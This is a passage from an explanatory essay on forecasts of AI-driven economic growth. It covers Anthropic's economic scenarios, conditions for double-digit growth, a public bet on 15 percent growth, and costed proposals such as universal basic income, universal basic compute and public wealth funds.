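Faster research contributes almost nothing. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. In the model, AI helps research mainly by enlarging the economy, which enlarges research budgets, and better research does not in turn produce better AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this estimate is probably a lower bound. The model can include self-improvement by AI only through the gain per use, which they assume.

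They also asked 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs, such as when AI will be able to run a small online business and how much time it will save. The answers imply median growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. In the Chicago Fed survey, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median for 2025–29 was 2.4 percent. The questions and dates differ, but some of the gap probably exists because people do not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy.

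### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas stop short of calling their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth a forecast. For growth to reach double digits, they argue, five assumptions must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. They do not shift their spending to messy jobs, to services valued for human contact, or to goods that need scarce physical inputs.
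3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology improves explosively.

The second is the weak-links argument applied to consumer spending. If AI makes legal advice nearly free and people spend the savings on childcare and seaside houses, GDP growth comes to depend on how fast the country can supply them.

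The third assumption sounds odd to many economists, since all income belongs to somebody who can spend it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post on Imas's blog, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who rely on jobs for income are also the people who buy the products. Anthropic's extreme scenario shows how demand could fall short. GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher, so the owners of capital would have to consume or invest nearly all of the extra output. They could invest in more data centres for a while, but only if they expected customers later.

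A year or more of double-digit growth does not require the fifth assumption, though, because the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no help from research. Sustaining double-digit growth is harder, and the fifth assumption, or a rapid advance in robotics, matters much more for that.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, challenge the second assumption more directly. They expected GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment and automation, to predict explosive growth, but in their simulations growth took off sooner than they expected and bottlenecks slowed it less. Growth exceeded 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once AI could do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much automation is possible, and workers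 cannot change jobs. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. Growth is this high in the model mainly because companies can expand an AI workforce far faster than a human population grows.

But GATE also predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and it implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. A model this wrong about investment probably omits something investors can see. GATE includes no delay for businesses to adopt AI and doesn't treat robotics separately, so it largely assumes Moll and Imas's first condition. The simulations are therefore good evidence that bottlenecks alone need not prevent rapid growth, but poor evidence about when it might start. Potlogea and Ho also reach a moderate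 conclusion, rejecting near-certainty on either side.

Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the gains have to spread to the rest of the economy. Faster research could push AI's reach and gain per use to the extreme values in Anthropic's model, but hospitals and builders might still be slow to adopt AI. If use stayed at the modest 20 percent, the product of reach, use and gain per use would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.08, a third of the extreme figure.

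Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. AI labs are about the most likely places for fast adoption, since their staff build the tools and don't need persuading to use them.

### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has put money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that he and four others agreed to in August. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

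MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent.

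That 20 percent is a rough guide to what the participants believe. A dollar may be worth less to the winner if the economy is growing explosively, which would lead the fast-growth side to demand better odds. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks, so he may value them differently from someone collecting cash.

The threshold is also high enough that Moll could win the bet even if growth far exceeded his baseline. If the economy grew by 12 percent every year from 2029 to 2033, he would win, although growth would be within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just enough for MacAskill to win. The scenario's 15.4 percent is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6 percent, or a little over 16 percent per person.

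### The labs' economists and their employers

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the five economists behind the scenarios, published an essay on X in July 2026 in which he found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory found that hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs had weakened, but he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, contrasted the essay with Amodei's warnings.

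Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. McCrory's data count against the early end of that period but provide little evidence about 2029 or 2030. The extreme scenario he helped write puts unemployment at 11.9 percent at the start of 2030, within Amodei's range. Nearly all the differences between the three scenarios appear after 2027, so a calm labour market in 2026 is consistent with all of them. Amodei emphasises one possible future, but his economists decline to say which of their scenarios is most likely.

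Some of Anthropic's technical staff expect much faster growth than either. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, advising people to factor "economic doublings" into their picture of the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100 percent a year, more than six times the rate in the company's extreme scenario.

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, was still in the post and recruiting for his team in August, according to *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026). At the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Portugal, he said that a task's exposure to AI does not mean AI will replace the person doing it, and that software jobs had not declined as many people had predicted (reported in Chinese by 杨 in *AI会带来失业？*). His view is far from Altman's economy of permanent deflation, but it concerns jobs and includes no growth rate.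 The company's economics team has lately concentrated on how customers use its products. Its paper *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that requests from businesses to large reasoning models have tripled in seven months. This is useful evidence about adoption, but the number of requests does not measure economic output.

The independence of economists employed by a lab is unusually easy to examine in Jones's case, because he wrote about growth both before and after he joined one. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) discloses that Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proof. He went on leave from Stanford and became a paid employee on 30 June. The money therefore cannot explain his argument in the article that weak links will slow AI's effects.

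The model he then helped write for Anthropic uses an elasticity of 0.5, higher than the value he and Tonetti assume, which makes bottlenecks weaker and growth faster. Acemoglu, the best-known sceptic, also used 0.5 in earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, and Jones is one of five authors. Both facts weaken the suspicion that Anthropic influenced the choice. The five thank Acemoglu and Moll for comments on an earlier version, and they published an online tool that lets anyone change the main assumptions.

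McCrory's essay is at least evidence that Anthropic lets its economists publish findings that fit poorly with what its chief executive says. It doesn't prove that they are independent, because a finding that AI has not put people out of work also helps a company that sells AI to employers. Access to data is a harder problem, because McCrory's comparison and the model's 14 percent starting figure both depend on records of how people use Claude. Outside economists can rerun the equations with different numbers, but only Anthropic has the underlying conversations, and it decides what to release from them.

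## Universal income, shares of compute and other remedies

Several people who predict an AI boom have also proposed ways to share its proceeds. Whether a country would need these schemes and could pay for them depends on how much AI adds to output and who receives the gains.

### Who would receive the gains

If US GDP in 2030 without AI is set at 100, workers would receive 60 and owners of capital 40. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, GDP is 132 and the labour share falls to 45 percent, so workers receive 59.4 (132 × 0.45) and owners 72.6. Workers as a group receive almost the same amount as they would have without AI, and owners receive the whole gain.

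Korinek and colleagues find that total pay in cognitive occupations falls 31 percent below its path without AI, while total pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount because workers such as electricians become relatively scarce. They calculate that the government could restore the cognitive workers' income by transferring about 9 percent of GDP to them, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead of its path without AI. Transfers that large have no precedent as a response to new technology. In the modest scenario there is little to compensate, because the labour share slips only from 60 to 59.4 percent and workers' total income is slightly higher than without AI.

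The case for redistribution is therefore strongest if the leaders' growth claims hold, which is also when a country could best afford it. But people can need help even when there is no boom to pay for it. In one version of the model, AI spreads as it does in the middle scenario but mostly replaces workers, who take a long time to find new jobs, and investors add little capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower. Restoring the cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain.

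### What $12,000 a year would cost

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. The United States has about 270 million adults, according to Census Bureau estimates, and its GDP in 2025 was about $31 trillion, according to official accounts. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or about 10.5 percent of GDP. The net cost would be lower, because someone who pays $12,000 more in tax and receives $12,000 is no worse off, and because the government could drop some existing benefits.

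The table applies the same payment, adjusted for inflation, to the three scenarios. It assumes that the number of adults stays the same and that GDP would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost as a share of GDP | 9.4% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Cost as a multiple of what AI adds to GDP | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Tax on all capital income that would cover it | 23% | 20% | 13% |

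With modest growth, nearly all the money would have to come from income people would have had without AI. A country could still choose to do that, but AI would not have made it affordable. In the extreme scenario, owners of capital could pay the whole cost and still have over 50 percent more income than they would have had without AI.

The tax rates in the last row are probably too low, because the model counts capital income before depreciation and a tax can discourage investment. Less investment would also lower wages. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but 9.2 percent lower if investors are much slower to supply new capital.

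### Altman's changing answer

Altman used to favour cash payments. He helped raise $60 million, including $14 million of his own, for what was then the largest experiment of its kind, according to *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* reports that the research group OpenResearch wanted to know whether free money would make people less motivated to work. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

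The economist Eva Vivalt and her co-authors found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Their annual income, excluding the payments, was roughly $1,500 to $2,000 lower, so they were still about $10,000 better off. They spent more, but the researchers found no direct evidence that recipients' health or access to care improved.

The experiment is useful evidence about an economy where jobs are available, but much weaker evidence about the extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and a small drop in people's willingness to work would hardly matter. It also raised no taxes and was too small to push up rents.

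In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a national fund, and that landowners pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land. He calculated that every adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. The plan required a very large tax but not unprecedented growth, since he assumed that company values would double over the decade, which he described as their average pace over the past century.

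By 2024 Sam Altman was raising the idea of universal basic compute. TechSpot quotes him as saying that everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning computing capacity for a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. In remarks quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he said the attraction was that "you own like part of the productivity". He did not say how large the slice would be or who would pay for it.

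The value of a share of compute would depend on whether people receive a fixed amount of computing or a fixed percentage of the total. If a fixed amount sells for $12,000 a year at first and the price of computing halves every year, it will sell for $1,500 after three years and $375 after five. It would still do the same work for someone who uses it to run a small business, but someone who sells it to pay the rent would lose about 97% of that income in five years.

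A fixed percentage of computing capacity would do better if total capacity grew fast enough. If capacity triples in a year while its price halves, the share is worth 1.5 times as much (3 × 0.5). If the price instead falls by 80 percent, as it did for the OpenAI model that Friar mentioned, the share is worth only 0.6 times as much. Even if AI companies earned $2 trillion a year and handed over all of it, each US adult would receive only about $7,400. Universal basic compute could therefore replace a wage only if the world spent far more than that on AI, or if housing and food also became much cheaper.

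On 30 April 2026 Altman told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in UBI "as much as I once did". He said a fixed payment might be useful but would not give people a share of the upside as the balance shifts from labour to capital. He now preferred collective ownership, whether of computing, company shares or something else.

He has a point about fast growth. In the extreme scenario, the $12,000 payment shrinks from 10.5 to 7.2 percent of GDP in a few years, so people who live on it fall behind everyone else, while an ownership stake would grow. But cash is safer under modest growth, because a stake loses value when AI companies disappoint investors, and people would then lose income they were relying on.

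### OpenAI's paper and the 5 percent stake

Altman's remark followed a 13-page policy paper that OpenAI published on 6 April. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay its returns directly to citizens. It suggests raising taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income or on AI profits, and possibly taxing automated labour, because payroll taxes will raise too little if income moves from wages to profits. Employers would pass on some of their savings as better benefits or trials of a four-day week. Unemployment insurance would expand automatically when labour market data worsened.

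OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives no tax rate and doesn't specify the fund's size or source of money, so nobody can work out what a citizen would receive or how much economic growth the payments would require. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them.

Critics disagreed about the paper's value. Sharon Goldman (2026) collected several responses in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, said she had heard all the ideas in Senate forums in 2023 and 2024, and that a way to carry them out was still missing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it better than OpenAI's earlier documents, but pointed out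 that a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president was campaigning against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Futurism complained that OpenAI was offering a wealth fund instead of expanding tested programmes such as unemployment insurance, but this is a little unfair because the paper proposes both.

Altman has since suggested that OpenAI and every other leading US lab give 5 percent of their shares to the wealth fund. It would resemble Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware calculates that OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. That is about $160 per US adult, and a yearly payout of 4 percent would give each about $6.

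A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June would go much further, imposing a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune). Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership, but not at that level. With a 4 percent annual payout, a fund that owned half of OpenAI would pay each adult only about $63 a year. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would require a fund of $81 trillion, about 95 times what OpenAI is worth. If the fund held 5 percent of each lab, the labs would together have to be worth more than fifty times current US GDP. A fund that owned only shares in AI companies could pay a modest bonus, but it could not provide a basic income under any growth forecast discussed so far.

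Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that investors said the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. The government would also have a conflict of interest, since it would own part of a company whose model releases it can delay. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

### High incomes, taxes and unemployment triggers

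Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, has called for federal cheques that provide a "universal HIGH INCOME". He argues that robots will produce so much growth that inflation won't follow, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). If "high" meant $60,000 a year per adult, the cheques would total $16.2 trillion a year, about half of current GDP. If the government created that money instead of raising it in taxes, prices would stay stable only if the output of things people want to buy also rose by about half. That would take 20 years at 2 percent growth and three years at 15 percent. Land near city centres could still become more expensive, because robots can't make more of it.

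Amodei has said more about who should pay. In his January essay he called for progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies, and warned that tech leaders who resisted would end up with badly designed ones. He also thought companies might one day keep paying staff long after their work stopped producing "economic value in the traditional sense", as Fortune quotes him. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in June he raised the possibility of a UBI funded by taxes on the companies involved or by higher capital gains taxes.

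Anthropic, Amodei's company, ties its proposals to unemployment rather than growth. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the measures for 5 percent unemployment include training grants, investment accounts that could hold stakes in AI companies, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. At 10 percent, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance. Basic income and wealth funds, paid for by new taxes, are possibilities only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Windfall Trust notes in *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* that Anthropic would also support slowing AI development if AI displaced workers faster than the economy could adjust, provided the slowdown applied to every company.

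Unemployment can be a poor guide to who needs help. The extreme scenario ends with 11.9 percent unemployment, which would call for the second set of measures. But if wages adjust freely, cognitive workers keep their jobs by accepting 42 percent less pay than they would have had without AI, and overall unemployment is 3.1 percent, too low for even the first set. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages and the labour share, but it does not say what level of either should trigger action.

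Other leaders have said less. Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that fair distribution was more of a political question. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with him, said in 2023 that people who lose their jobs to AI would need material compensation, but neither man gave an amount in these remarks.

### What economists prefer

Karger and colleagues report that 71.8 percent of economists in the Chicago Fed survey supported a less ambitious remedy, retraining for workers affected by AI, while 37.4 percent supported UBI and 13.7 percent supported a government job guarantee. The public supported both the targeted and the broad measures. The economists' preferences are consistent with their forecast of 2.5 percent growth, under which most people would still have jobs and there would be no large windfall to share.

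Some evidence supports retraining. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by almost four months and raised total earnings by more than $18,000 per person. A programme like that would probably be enough in Anthropic's modest scenario, where cognitive employment falls by 0.5 percent. In the extreme scenario it falls by 21.5 percent, which amounts to about one in eight of all workers. Retraining would still be worthwhile, since wages outside cognitive work are a third higher than without AI, but that advantage might disappear if robots can do that work too. Retraining would also do little to stop income moving from workers to owners.

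Acemoglu would rather change what companies build. In a July 2026 essay, he argued for AI that makes workers better at their jobs, such as a tool that shows teachers where a pupil is likely to struggle. He wants governments to subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising and create a market for high-quality data. He also wants equal tax rates on labour and capital, because current taxes can make automation profitable even when it wastes resources.

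Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. With a 25 percent tax on labour and 5 percent on capital, the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm automates. With 15 percent on both, the worker costs $115 and the machine $126.50, so the firm keeps the worker. Equalising the rates saves the job when the machine costs only slightly more than the worker before tax, which is common if AI is as limited as Acemoglu expects. If the machine costs $20, no plausible tax change saves the job, although a higher tax on capital would still raise money from the income that has shifted to capital.

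Anton Korinek, the lead economist on Anthropic's scenarios, has focused on the case where work stops providing enough income. In a 2024 paper that Karger and colleagues summarise, he modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes. Retraining would not help in that economy, because machines can do the new jobs as well, so people need an income that does not depend on work. In earlier research with Megan Juelfs, he concluded that society should phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and get little from their jobs apart from pay. Phasing out work would be a mistake under modest growth, since workers would still earn almost 60 percent of national income and the economy would lose what they produce.

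Acemoglu and Korinek mostly give advice for different futures, and a government doesn't have to decide in advance which one to plan for. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that tax rates or dividends could respond to indicators such as the labour share. For example, if the labour share fell below 60 percent of GDP, a government could raise the difference by taxing capital income and divide the money equally among adults. In 2030 each adult would receive about $770 in the modest scenario and $24,600 in the extreme one, in today's dollars. Owners of capital would keep 40 percent of GDP in both cases, and in the extreme scenario they would still be about a third richer than they would have been without AI.
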